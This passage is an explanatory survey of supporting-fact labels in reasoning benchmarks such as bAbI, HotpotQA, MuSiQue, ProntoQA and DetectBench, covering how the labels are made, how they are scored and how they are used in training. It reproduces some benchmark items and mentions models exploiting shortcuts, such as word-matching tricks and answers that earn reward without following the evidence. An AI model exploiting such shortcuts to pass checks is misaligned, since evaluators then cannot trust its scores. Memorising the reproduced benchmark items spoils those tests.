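# Supporting-Fact Labels in Reasoning Benchmarks

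## What a supporting-fact label is and how benchmarks make one

A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. In some benchmarks for reasoning over text, the makers also mark the statements that justify the answer to each question. These statements are called supporting facts, and the marks are called supporting-fact labels. Developers use the labels to train a model to identify which statements matter as well as to answer the question. Evaluators ask a model to name the statements it needed and score its list against the labels.

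One of the simplest cases is a story from bAbI, a set of twenty toy tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, designed at Facebook AI Research so that each would test a single skill. In task 2 a model reads statements like these:

1. John is in the playground.
2. John picked up the football.
3. Bob went to the kitchen.

The model then has to say where the football is. The answer is the playground, and a reader gets it by combining statements 1 and 2, since neither mentions both the football and a place. A question that requires combining two or more facts is a multi-hop question. The context is all the text the model receives with the question. Statements 1 and 2 are the labelled set. Statement 3 is a distractor because it is in the context but not in the labelled set.

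A set of statements is sufficient if the answer follows from it. Statements 1 and 2 form a sufficient set, and so do all three together, because Bob's trip to the kitchen doesn't affect the answer. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one statement makes it insufficient. The set of statements 1 and 2 is minimal, but the whole story isn't, because statement 3 can be removed. A single fact is necessary if the answer does not follow from the rest of the context. Statements 1 and 2 are both necessary here.

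In notation, let $C$ be the context, $a$ the answer, and $S \vdash a$ short for "$a$ follows from $S$". For any $S \subseteq C$:

- $S$ is sufficient when $S \vdash a$.
- $S$ is minimal when $S \vdash a$ and, for every $s \in S$, $S \setminus \{s\} \nvdash a$.
- A fact $f \in C$ is necessary when $C \setminus \{f\} \nvdash a$.

If adding statements can never undo a conclusion, the necessary facts are exactly those that appear in every minimal set. Removing any other fact leaves at least one minimal set intact, so the answer still follows, whereas removing a fact that all the minimal sets share leaves no way to derive it. When a context has only one minimal set, as in the football story, that set contains exactly the necessary facts, and a careful labeller has only one set to mark. When a context has several, the labelled set can include facts that aren't necessary.

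The condition about extra statements holds for deduction. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts deduction with defeasible inference, where new knowledge can overturn a conclusion. Inferences from stories are defeasible, even when the stories are very short. In bAbI's counting task, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, gets some milk and takes an apple, and the model has to say how many things he is holding. The lines about the milk and the apple form a minimal set that gives the right answer, two. But deleting only the line about dropping the football from the full story changes the answer to three, so that line is necessary even though this minimal set leaves it out. Saying that an answer "follows from" the story also relies on assumptions that no sentence states, such as that a ball goes where its carrier goes and that the reader has heard about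 every relevant event.

### Labels from a simulator

bAbI's stories come out of a program that works like an old text adventure game. It holds a small world of people, places and objects, and its characters take actions subject to rules: nobody can drop what they are not carrying or pick up what someone else already has. Task 2 needs only the actions go, get and drop. A run of the program yields a list of commands such as "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football", and a simple grammar turns each command into a sentence, choosing among synonyms (picked up, got, grabbed, took). The vocabulary is about 150 words. The program can then pose a question about the state of the world and read off the true answer, since it has the world in memory.

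To produce the label, the program also has to track how a reader could have found the answer. The published generator code, *bAbI tasks*, a rewrite of the original, keeps a record of what a reader of the story knows so far, separate from its record of the story's world. Every new line updates the reader's record, which stores each piece of knowledge with the actions it came from. When the program generates a question, it looks up the sources of the answer and prints their line numbers.

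The blog post *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks* reproduces an item in which Mary grabs a football on line 2, moves to the garden on line 5 and goes to the office on line 6. The answer line ends with "office 2 6", which gives the answer and the line numbers of its supporting facts. Line 5 is not labeled because line 6 gives Mary's later location.

These labels are as reliable as the program that generates them. Under the simulator's rules, the answer follows from the marked lines, and no annotator can mark the wrong sentence by mistake. Human judgement comes in earlier, when a programmer decides what counts as a source. For example, one person might include Daniel picking up and dropping the football in the justification for "two", while another might leave out both events because they cancel. The programmer has to make this choice once, and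 it applies to every story the generator produces.

bAbI's labels work at the grain of the sentence, and their original use was in training. For each task Weston and colleagues provided 1,000 training questions with answers and relevant statements, which a learner was free to use or ignore. Training on both is strong supervision, while training on answers alone is weak supervision. The published test score was accuracy on answers only, with 95% as a self-confessedly arbitrary pass mark. Weston and colleagues also conceded that supporting facts are a far stronger form of help than a developer can usually expect to have.

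### Labels from the people who write the questions

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) replaced toy stories with Wikipedia and the simulator with crowd workers. Yang and colleagues took the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article and recorded which other articles it linked to. Because a link usually signals a relation between two things, linked articles are a good source of two-step questions. For example, to learn when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader goes from the article on Radiohead to the one on Thom Yorke. Yang and colleagues call the connecting item, here Yorke, the bridge entity. They restricted bridges to hand-picked categories of pages because many articles link to countries without having much in common with them, and because subjects such as the IPv4 protocol are too technical for most crowd workers to write good questions about.

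From there the procedure runs as follows.

1. A program draws two paragraphs. Three times in four it picks a linked pair, and otherwise it picks two items from one of 42 lists of similar things, for questions that compare them.
2. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk reads the two paragraphs, writes a question that needs both, and gives the answer.
3. The same worker marks the sentences that determine the answer.
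4. A search program takes the finished question and fetches eight more Wikipedia paragraphs with similar wording. It shuffles these distractors in with the two labelled paragraphs, and the resulting ten are the context.

This produced 112,779 questions. (In a harder version of the test, a model gets no prepared context and has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.)

Each label is a sentence, stored as the title of a paragraph and the sentence's position in it. What it guarantees is fairly modest: the person who wrote the question thought that this sentence helped to justify the answer. The paper's stated aim was stricter, since Yang and colleagues wanted the facts "necessary to arrive at the answer", but the procedure has no step that tests necessity. Their own showcase example illustrates the gap. The question asks for the earlier band of the member of Mother Love Bone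 who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out, and the answer is Malfunkshun. The two paragraphs have eight sentences between them, and the worker marked five:

- Sentence 1 names Malfunkshun as the band behind an album.
- Sentence 2 gives its lead singer as Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone.
- Sentence 4 introduces Mother Love Bone as a rock band from Seattle.
- Sentence 6 praises Wood's contribution as its frontman.
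- Sentence 7 reports that Wood died days before the planned release of "Apple".

Sentences 1, 2 and 7 seem to be enough. Where Mother Love Bone came from is irrelevant to the question, and sentence 2 already places Wood in the band. A worker could also mark sentences 4 and 6 in good faith, because they help a reader see who is who, but the labelled set would then be sufficient without being minimal.

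Annotators often disagree about which sentences count as supporting facts. For its human baseline, *HotpotQA* (2018) had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 sampled questions and mark their own supporting facts. The new worker who agreed best with the original one gave the identical answer 83.6% of the time, but marked the identical set of sentences only 61.5% of the time. Their sets still scored about 90 on the 100-point overlap score defined below, so the typical disagreement is over a borderline sentence. The paper suggests that marking facts may be "inherently more subjective" than answering.

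Workers mark the supporting sentences before the search program fetches the distractors, so any useful information in the distractors goes unmarked. Some questions also don't need both paragraphs. Yang and colleagues read 100 questions from the development and test sets and judged that about 6% were answerable from one paragraph and 2% had no answer. They also labeled 18,089 mostly single-hop questions "easy" and kept them in the training data.

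### Labels inherited from simpler questions

HotpotQA's annotators look at two paragraphs and try to think of a hard question. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) instead chains single-hop questions from five existing datasets. Each of these questions is already paired with a paragraph and an answer, so the paragraphs for the questions in a chain form its supporting-fact label without extra labelling.

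The answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. The first answer is a named entity that appears in the second question, so the two questions can be combined into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The labelled set is the two paragraphs that answer the original questions. Before accepting a pair, the program checks that the paragraphs differ and that the final answer does not already appear in the first question. It also runs a Wikipedia search and two language tools to check that both mentions of the shared name refer to the same person or thing. Longer chains have three or four hops, and some branch.

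Chaining alone does not make every hop matter. Suppose the context mentions only one person who succeeded anybody. A model could then find Pohamba without knowing anything about Nujoma. Trivedi and colleagues put a number on the danger. If a model gets each hop right with probability $p$, it completes $k$ hops with probability at most $p^k$, which for $p = 0.9$ and four hops is about 0.66. If it can also guess the last hop on its own with probability $r = 0.8$, skipping the reasoning pays better than doing it. So they demanded that a strong trained model $M$ should fail in two situations:

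$$M(q_i^{m_j}; C) \neq a_i \quad \text{and} \quad M(q_i; \varnothing) \neq a_i$$

The left-hand condition removes the previous answer $a_j$ from the sub-question $q_i$ and keeps the context. The right-hand condition removes the context and leaves the sub-question whole, which catches questions the model can answer from memory. For simplicity, the actual filtering used this memory test only on opening questions. Only 26.5% of later questions passed their filter.

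Next, the program builds a context of 20 paragraphs. It draws the distractors from paragraphs that support other single-hop questions, so that they look like plausible evidence, and searches for them using a query with all the intermediate answers removed. After these automated steps, 17 crowd workers, chosen from 100 who tried out, checked that the linked mentions refer to the same thing (they agreed 92% of the time) and then wrote a natural-sounding question covering the whole chain. The finished set has 24,814 questions.

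A MuSiQue label guarantees that each marked paragraph contains the answer to one known step, and that particular models from 2021 mostly could not do the later steps without the earlier ones. The second guarantee applies only to those models and depends on cut-off scores that Trivedi and colleagues chose after reading sample predictions. Human readers largely agreed with the labels. When three annotators each answered 125 questions and marked the evidence, their majority choice of paragraphs scored 93.9 out of 100 for overlap with the labels.

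MuSiQue does not mark which sentences in a supporting paragraph contain the evidence, and its source paragraphs can be up to 300 words long. Unlike HotpotQA, it does record the sub-questions and their intermediate answers, according to the comparison in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). Those records have kept the dataset in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, trains models on the released sub-questions and then tests whether they can answer the full questions directly.

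Alongside MuSiQue, *ConRAG* (2026) describes a dataset of 192,606 questions, each labeled with a list of evidence triples of the form (subject, relation, object) instead of passages of text. Some of the questions use a rule to merge two relations into one. For example, a father's father becomes a paternal grandfather, so the wording doesn't mention the person in between.

### Labels from a generated proof

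ProntoQA, a benchmark by Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, starts from the reasoning and writes the text last.

1. A program invents a small hierarchy of three to ten concepts, in which, say, cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals. Some concepts get a property, such as not being herbivorous.
2. It picks a starting concept at random and places an individual there: Fae is a cat.
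3. It climbs the hierarchy one step at a time. Each step applies the same rule, modus ponens: from "all $f$ are $g$" and "$x$ is $f$", conclude "$x$ is $g$". The program stores the premises and the conclusion of every step, and stops after a preset number of steps.
4. It turns the hierarchy into the sentences of the context, and the end of the proof into a true-or-false question.

In the paper's main example, the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous, and the text gives eight statements. The answer follows from three of them. "Fae is a cat" and "each cat is a carnivore" imply that Fae is a carnivore, and "every carnivore is not herbivorous" then implies that Fae is not herbivorous. The other five statements are about mammals, vertebrates and animals and lead away from the answer.

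This kind of label lists the supporting premises and also specifies which ones go together, in which order, and what each combination produces. Because every example has a unique proof under the one permitted rule, the premises of that proof are the only minimal set, and each of them is necessary. None of the other three benchmarks can guarantee that for every question. Saparov and He still had to add a safeguard against one shortcut. Each property appeared exactly once in the early contexts, so a model could answer by finding the word "vertebrate" and checking whether "not" came before it. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, got nearly every answer right on such examples. The program now invents an unrelated concept and gives it the opposite property, as in "every insect is not a vertebrate". It inserts that sentence somewhere in the text.

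The main remaining human judgement is how strictly to compare a model's proof with the stored one. For example, a model may go straight from the two rules to "every cat is not herbivorous" and apply that to Fae. This uses the same three premises, but in a different tree and with a rule that the generator never uses. Saparov and He therefore computed several versions of proof accuracy, only some of which accept such steps. This precision requires a narrow and stilted world, with template sentences, one rule of inference, and at most five steps in their experiments.

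### Scoring a match

When labels are sets of sentences or paragraphs, precision, recall and F1 are calculated the same way in every benchmark. Let $L$ be the set of labelled facts and $N$ the set of facts the model names. Precision is the share of $N$ that is in $L$, and recall is the share of $L$ that is in $N$. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

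$$P = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N|}, \qquad R = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Exact match is 1 if $N = L$ and 0 otherwise. Authors usually multiply these scores by 100.

HotpotQA also scores the answer by the same formulas, applied to words instead of facts. Its scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first puts everything in lower case and strips out punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". It then combines the two halves into joint F1, by multiplying the precisions and the recalls before taking the harmonic mean:

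$$P_{joint} = P_{ans} \cdot P_{sup}, \qquad R_{joint} = R_{ans} \cdot R_{sup}, \qquad F_{1,joint} = \frac{2 P_{joint} R_{joint}}{P_{joint} + R_{joint}}$$

Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the set of supporting facts are both exactly right. The script scores each question separately and then averages over the questions.

Suppose a model answers the Malfunkshun question with "the band Malfunkshun" and names sentences 1, 2 and 7 as supporting facts. The labelled set is {1, 2, 4, 6, 7}.

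| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Supporting facts | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Joint | 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50 | 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |

The answer loses precision because "band" is not in the official answer. The supporting facts lose recall because the model left out sentences 4 and 6, although the three sentences it named are arguably enough. Adding the other two would have raised its supporting-fact F1 to 1. The score measures agreement with the labelled set, so when that set includes more sentences than necessary, a model that names only the necessary ones gets a lower score.

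Whether a scorer counts sentences or paragraphs also changes the result. Sentences 1 and 2 come from one of the labelled paragraphs and sentence 7 from the other, so a scorer that counts paragraphs, as MuSiQue's does, would give the same list of facts a perfect 1. Trivedi and colleagues used paragraph-level scores for both benchmarks when they compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA. A reader comparing support scores across the two benchmarks needs to check that both were calculated that way.

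If the model replies "Malfunkshun" and names exactly sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, it gets full marks on every measure in the table. Researchers would disagree about what this match with the labels shows about the model. Some would take its list as an explanation of how it reached the answer. Others would say that it has reproduced a crowd worker's list and may have reached the answer some other way.

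## The view that naming the right facts explains the answer

Yang and colleagues, who built HotpotQA, treated a correct list of supporting facts as an explanation of the answer. They objected that earlier datasets provided only "distant supervision", or training on answers alone. They thought this made it hard for a model to learn the reasoning behind an answer or to explain one. They expected fact labels to help with both, and they tested a model's explainability by checking whether the facts it named matched the labelled ones.

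The view is appealing because a model might get the right answer by luck, or by picking the only date in a paragraph, but it is much less likely to pick the right handful of sentences that way from the few dozen in a HotpotQA context. Teachers rely on the same principle when they ask pupils to underline the lines they used.

The argument combines a claim about training with a claim about explanation. The training claim is easy to test by training a model with and without the labels and comparing its answers. The explanation claim is harder to test, because a model could learn to produce the right list of facts alongside the right answer without deriving either from the other. Most of the published evidence is about the training claim.

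### Training on the labels in bAbI

Weston and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a story word by word, on 1,000 questions with answers and no labels. It scored 20% on both the task with two supporting facts and the task with three. A bAbI story typically has six locations, so guessing would score about the same.

They then tried memory networks, which store each statement separately and answer in steps. The network scores every statement against the question and picks the best match, then scores the statements again against the question and the first pick together, and picks another. Finally, it ranks the possible answer words against everything it has picked. In the football story, the question leads to "John picked up the football", which leads to "John is in the playground". During training, the labels identify the statement the network should pick at each step. Trained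 with these labels, it scored 100% on questions that needed two facts but only 20% on those that needed three, because the original design always stops after two picks. A version that learns when to stop scored 100% on both.

The memory network in this comparison differs from the LSTM in both its design and its training data. Labels alone weren't enough, since a more conventional system that also trained on them, with help from outside language tools, scored 74% on questions needing two facts and 17% on those needing three.

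Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, kept the step-by-step design and dropped the labels. At each step, their network takes a weighted mixture of all the statements instead of picking one. Because the weights can vary smoothly, the network can learn them from errors in the final answer alone. They also tested a memory network that replaces the labels with a rule of thumb, which requires the first statement picked to share a word with the question and the second to share words with the first statement and the answer.

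| System | Trained on | Training questions | Two facts (% correct) | Three facts (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Answers | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Memory network, two picks | Answers and labels | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Memory network, learns when to stop | Answers and labels | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory network, word-sharing rule | Answers | 1,000 | 57.2 | 23.6 |
| End-to-end memory network | Answers | 1,000 | 91.7 | 59.7 |
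| End-to-end memory network, larger version | Answers | 10,000 | 99.7 | 97.9 |

Training without the labels lowered accuracy on the three-fact task by about 40 points with 1,000 questions, but by only about two with 10,000 questions and a larger network. On these toy stories, the labels mostly reduced the amount of training data needed. The model's design also mattered a good deal, since the LSTM did not improve with the extra questions and stayed below 20% accuracy on both tasks.

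A network trained without supporting-fact labels can still put its weight on the labelled sentences. In one story John takes some milk and later moves to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. At the first step, the network put 88% of its weight on the sentence about John taking the milk. It put all of its weight on that sentence at the second step, and all of it on the sentence about his move to the hallway at the third. Those are the two labelled sentences. The network never saw the labels, so it can't have learned to imitate them, and the weights are part of how it computes the answer. This is about the best evidence there is for the view, although Sukhbaatar and colleagues illustrate it with individual stories and don't report how often it happens.

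A decade later, Das, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, put a similar memory inside a language model. Their system, MemReasoner, turns each statement into a vector, keeps track of the order, and retrieves the statement that best fits the question. It adds that statement to the question, retrieves again, and writes its answer from the last statement retrieved. The labels are used to apply an extra penalty whenever the system retrieves the wrong statement.

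On bAbI's two-fact task, MemReasoner scored 39.5% when trained on answers alone, mostly because of errors at the second retrieval. Supporting-fact labels on 1% of the training examples raised this to 74.4%, and labels on all of them raised it to 99.6%. On a task about chains of variables, where one line sets a variable to a number and another sets a second variable equal to the first, 1% of the labels raised accuracy from 28.1% to above 90%. Labels also helped when Das and colleagues replaced every location in the bAbI test stories with one the model had not seen in training. Accuracy was 20.7% without labels, 49.6% with 1% of them and 63.9% with all of them.

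Results from two other language models complicate this view. Without any labels, RMT, which reads a text in segments and carries a memory from one to the next, scored 97.5% on the ordinary two-fact test, and Mamba, which compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state, scored 95%. Both did much worse on the new locations, where a full set of labels lowered RMT's score from 0.6% to 0% and raised Mamba's from 34.5% to 45.2%. On longer texts, the labels made little or no difference to either model.

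However, these models were trained on the labels in different ways. RMT and Mamba learned to write out the supporting facts when given a separate prompt, whereas MemReasoner had to use the facts it retrieved to produce its answer. It seems plausible that labels help most when a model has to use the facts it chooses to answer the question, and that reciting facts on request is a different skill. The experiment can't settle this because the models differ in many other ways.

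### HotpotQA's first results

HotpotQA's baseline is closer to the reciting kind. Yang and colleagues took a standard question-answering network of the time and added a classifier that estimates the probability that each sentence is a supporting fact. They trained both parts together, with shared lower layers. The model can still take its answer from a sentence that the classifier rejects.

On the development questions, with ten paragraphs of context, the 2018 model scored 58.3 for answer F1, 66.7 for supporting-fact F1 and 40.9 for joint F1. It got the answer and the whole set of facts exactly right on 11.6% of questions. When it had to search Wikipedia for itself, joint F1 fell to 17.7. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The comparisons behind them have aged better:

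| What the model trained on or read | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs, no training on the labels | 56.2 |
| Ten paragraphs, with training on the labels | 58.3 |
| Only the two labelled paragraphs | 63.6 |
| Only the labelled sentences | 67.0 |

Training on the labels raised the score by about 2 points over a model trained without them, while giving the model only the labelled sentences raised it by more than 10, to 67.0. Yang and colleagues treated the larger gain as an estimate of how much strong supervision could achieve, and concluded that their way of using the labels was probably far from the best. That may be right, but a model given only the relevant sentences no longer has to find them, and much of the gain came from removing the eight distractor paragraphs. The 67.0 therefore shows that the labelled sentences contain what the model needs, but it is weak evidence of how much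 the model could learn from being told which sentences they are.

When the model received only the two labelled paragraphs, it marked supporting facts as well as the crowd workers did but answered less accurately. If naming the facts explained the answer, one would expect a model that names them as well as people do to answer more accurately than this one did.

### Shortcuts and changed questions

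Label training might still make a model reason better in ways that an ordinary test can't detect. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, looked for such effects with a model based on BigBird, a language model that can handle long texts. They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a large multi-hop dataset built on Wikipedia, and a subset of about 4,600 HotpotQA questions. Both datasets include supporting facts and reasoning steps written as triples, such as (Charles of Valois, father, Philip III of France).

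Adding supporting facts to the training raised answer F1 from 77.9 to 78.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 66.4 to 69.0 on the HotpotQA subset. Adding the triples as well raised the scores to 79.4 and 69.4. The gains are similar in size to the one Yang and colleagues found.

Supporting facts in both datasets are disproportionately the first sentences of their paragraphs, so a model can do well by favouring those sentences. To test for this shortcut, Ho and colleagues disturbed the pattern by inserting one or two harmless sentences into each paragraph, then measured how far the exact-match score for answers fell.

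| Inserted sentences | 2Wiki, answers only | 2Wiki, with supporting facts | HotpotQA subset, answers only | HotpotQA subset, with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated | 13.4% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| One related | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.0% | −0.5% |
| Related, then unrelated | 12.3% | 11.2% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Unrelated, then related | 19.0% | 17.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% |

The model that also trained on supporting facts usually lost less, as the view predicts, but the effect is modest. On the HotpotQA subset, which has only 917 test questions, the differences come to a few dozen questions at most, and some reversed when training also included the triples. Ho and colleagues describe the benefit there as inconsistent. The benefit may also be limited because, if the labels themselves favour first sentences, a model can learn the same bias by learning to predict them.

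Changing the questions gave clearer evidence against the view. Ho and colleagues reversed comparisons, so that "Who was born first?" became "Who was born later?", and replaced some two-step questions with one of their steps. A model that had worked through the original reasoning should cope with both changes. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match fell from 72.0 to 37.1 for the answer-only model and from 72.8 to 34.3 for the model with supporting facts. On HotpotQA, the labels made little difference on the larger set of changed questions, and the model with them did slightly worse on a smaller, human-checked set.

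Correct triples did not reliably lead to correct answers either. The model that trained on everything produced the correct triples for 6,450 of the changed 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, but answered only 37.5% of those correctly. For example, it could correctly state who someone's father was and still get the question about the father wrong. Ho and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the model learned the triples as a classification task but had to answer in response to a question. Even so, the triples fall well short of an explanation that determines the answer.

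### Clues in detective stories

HotpotQA's supporting facts often share words with the question, which makes them fairly easy to find. DetectBench, a set of 3,928 multiple-choice detective puzzles, is meant to remove that help. *Piecing Together Clues* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it on the premise that a solver has to find the key clues before any useful reasoning can begin. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rewrote puzzles from public websites into a standard form, and human annotators checked the results. Each label quotes the clues from the story and sets out the steps that lead from them to the answer. The paper's later version, *DetectBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reports an average of 4.55 clues and 7.62 steps per puzzle.

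In one puzzle, somebody has murdered a novelist in her home. The building's administrator says he saw a man "hurrying down from Irena's floor" but couldn't tell whether the man had entered her room. Those two statements are the labelled clues. The official reasoning is that only someone on her floor could have seen the man leave it, but the second statement implies that the administrator wasn't there. He is therefore lying and is probably the killer. A sceptical reader might find these clues insufficient.

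The language model copies its clues or writes them in its own words, so there are no sentence numbers to compare. Gu and colleagues therefore score the text with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes precision, recall and F1 from its length. Suppose the label is "he saw a man about 30 years old hurrying down from Irena's floor", which has 13 words, and the model writes "a man hurrying down from Irena's floor". All seven of the model's words match, so precision is 1, recall is 7/13 and F1 is 0.70. The same clue in different words would score far lower.

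In January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 44.4 for finding clues and answered 56.5% of the puzzles correctly. Human participants, who underlined the sentences they found useful, scored 64.7 for finding clues and answered 74.1% correctly on a sample from the development set. Gu and colleagues found that better clue-finding was associated with better answers across models and prompting methods, and took this as confirmation that the labels capture something important about reasoning.

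Gu and colleagues' own results suggest a more complicated relationship between finding the clues and answering correctly. Stronger models tend to be better at most things, so a correlation across models is weak evidence that finding the clues produces the answers. For GPT-4 Turbo alone, accuracy and clue score often diverged. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 60.7% but lowered its clue score from 44.4 to 31.4. The prompt with the best accuracy, 61.9%, had a clue score of 28.6. The lower clue scores may be partly due to the scoring method, if a model that reasons at length rewords the clues. The prompt that Gu and colleagues designed, which tells the model to list every possible clue and connect them before answering, had a clue score of 45.5 and an accuracy of 61.5%.

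They also gave the models the clues. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose by about 8 points, but GPT-3.5's rose by only 2, and that of Llama 2 Chat, a small open model, barely changed. Giving GPT-4 Turbo the answer instead raised its accuracy to 99% but its clue score by only 3 points. So the weaker models could fail to use clues they had been given, and GPT-4 Turbo could know the answer without being able to identify the labelled clues.

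Training again gave more encouraging results. After fine-tuning (further training) on fewer than 400 puzzles with annotated reasoning, Llama 2 Chat's score rose from 10.8 to 40.9 on clues and from 47.5% to 58.3% on answers. The training examples included the reasoning steps as well as the clues, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the clues.

### Fact prediction in 2026

Yang and colleagues' argument about distant supervision has reappeared in work on reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) argues that a reward for the answer alone may not separate reasoning that follows the evidence from guesses that exploit patterns in the answer options. It proposes rewarding agreement with the chain of facts from which the question was generated.

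The problem is most serious for search agents, models that search over several rounds before answering. An agent might run three perfect searches and then get the final step wrong, and an answer-only reward would penalize the searches along with the mistake. For this reason, *S^3-R1* (2026) averages the exact-match score with the share of labelled documents that the agent retrieved. *SEEDS* (2026) describes a bonus for opening the documents that contain HotpotQA's supporting facts. A document about the bridge entity earns credit even if it doesn't contain the answer.

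*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) reports that rewarding small models for covering the required evidence raised every score in its HotpotQA comparison, including retrieval precision, which rose from 29.2 to 30.8. On MuSiQue, precision fell from 14.6 to 13.7 while the other scores rose. Evidence coverage is a useful training signal, but it explains little about an answer, because opening a document shows only that the agent had it in view.

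Some recent work does use the labels to judge explanations. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) describes a model that learns to highlight parts of a text for a second model, whose weights stay fixed. The highlights might work for some odd reason, such as a formatting quirk that the second model responds to, so the paper compares them with HotpotQA's labelled facts. The overlap had an F1 of 0.68 for the smallest highlighter and 0.78 for the largest, although none was trained on the labels.

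This is a stronger argument than HotpotQA's baseline could support. That model was trained on the labels, so its agreement with them may only show that it learned what crowd workers mark. When a highlighter picks much the same sentences because they help another model answer, the agreement is independent support for the labels. It also suggests that the highlights are meaningful, though the second model sees the rest of the text too and could be using it.

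When a model simply reports its facts next to its answer, one can improve while the other gets worse. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a method for refining a language model's instructions, evaluated mainly by joint F1 on HotpotQA. The first version drew lessons only about how to reach the answer, and GPT-4o's answer F1 went up while its supporting-fact F1 went down. The next version therefore stated that better answers with worse facts didn't count as progress.

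*XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual version of the task, gives perhaps the fullest recent defence of scoring supporting facts. Its best system reached 51.6 for answer F1 and 40.5 for joint F1, and scoring answers alone would hide this gap. *XHotpotQA* argues that sentence-level facts expose failures in choosing evidence, help to trace errors to their source, and stop an unsupported answer from counting as a full success. Some of the gap comes from the measure itself, because joint F1 can never exceed answer F1. Even HotpotQA's crowd workers scored 91.4 for answer F1 and 82.6 for joint F1. *XHotpotQA* also concedes that a system may find a different but equally correct chain of facts, and proposes that future releases accept such alternatives or check whether the answer follows from the facts the system named.

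## The view that the labels are for locating errors

Labels can help trace errors to their source even if a list of facts doesn't explain how a model reached its answer. If an answer is wrong, the evaluator checks whether the system had the labelled facts, and so learns which part to repair.

Most systems that researchers examine in this way combine a retriever, which searches a collection of texts for passages, with a language model, which uses those passages to answer the question. A labelled fact counts as found if the retriever fetched its passage, whether or not the model mentions it. Every question then falls into one of four groups.

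| Labelled facts | Answer | What this suggests | What this cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| All found | Right | The system worked as intended | That the model used the facts, since it may have known the answer already |
| All found | Wrong | The trouble came after the search | Whether the model misread the facts, lost them among distractors, or had labels that don't suffice |
| Some missed | Right | Something else was enough | Whether that was another passage, memory or luck |
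| Some missed | Wrong | The search fell short | That finding the missing facts would have fixed the answer |

Suppose a system answers ten questions, each with two labelled passages. It retrieves both passages for questions 1 to 6, and gets 1, 2 and 3 right. It misses at least one passage for questions 7 to 10, and gets only 7 right. The system had retrieved both labelled passages for three of its six wrong answers. Fetching the missing passages can therefore correct at most the other three, for a score of 7 instead of 4, unless the better search also changes what else the model reads. A score of 5 or 6 is more likely, because the system got only half of its answers right when it had both passages.

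### Wrong answers with nothing missing

*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) fills in part of this table for a retrieval system built on GPT-4o. One copy of the model splits the question into sub-questions, a second picks the passages that bear on them, and a third searches the rejected passages for anything the second missed. GPT-4o then answers from the selected passages.

| Benchmark | Share of wrong answers that came with every labelled passage | Share of questions answered correctly when a labelled passage was missing |
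|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.7% | 24.5% |
| MuSiQue | 53.6% | 15.2% |
| MultiHopRAG (news articles) | 12.9% | 64.3% |

For more than half of the wrong answers on MuSiQue, the retriever had found all the labeled supporting facts. Nahid and Rafiei conclude that these errors come from the answering model, not the retriever.

The two columns use different totals. The 53.6% is 97 of the 181 wrong answers, while the 15.2% is a share of the questions with at least one passage missing. A reader can't use these percentages to rebuild the four groups or work out how much a missing passage raises the chance of a wrong answer. The first column also depends on how well the search works. On MultiHopRAG, PRISM retrieved only 42% of the labelled passages, so few wrong answers could have come with a complete set. The 12.9% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o reads news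 articles especially well.

*StepGap* (2026) gives all four counts for 82 questions. It uses an automatic checker instead of a benchmark's labels to decide whether the retrieved passages support each step of the reasoning.

| | At least one unsupported step | No unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 56 | 13 |
| Right answer | 12 | 1 |

In about 80% of the wrong answers, the first unsupported step was due to missing evidence, and *StepGap* concludes that retrieval is the main cause of failure. But the checker found an unsupported step behind 81% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones, so in this sample an unsupported step does not predict a wrong answer. The checker may flag too many steps, or the model may often answer correctly without the evidence, but thirteen right answers are too few to tell.

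### One cause for each wrong answer

A wrong answer can have more than one thing wrong with it. The search may miss one passage while the model misreads another. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, gave each wrong answer exactly one cause by going down a list and stopping at the first item that fitted:
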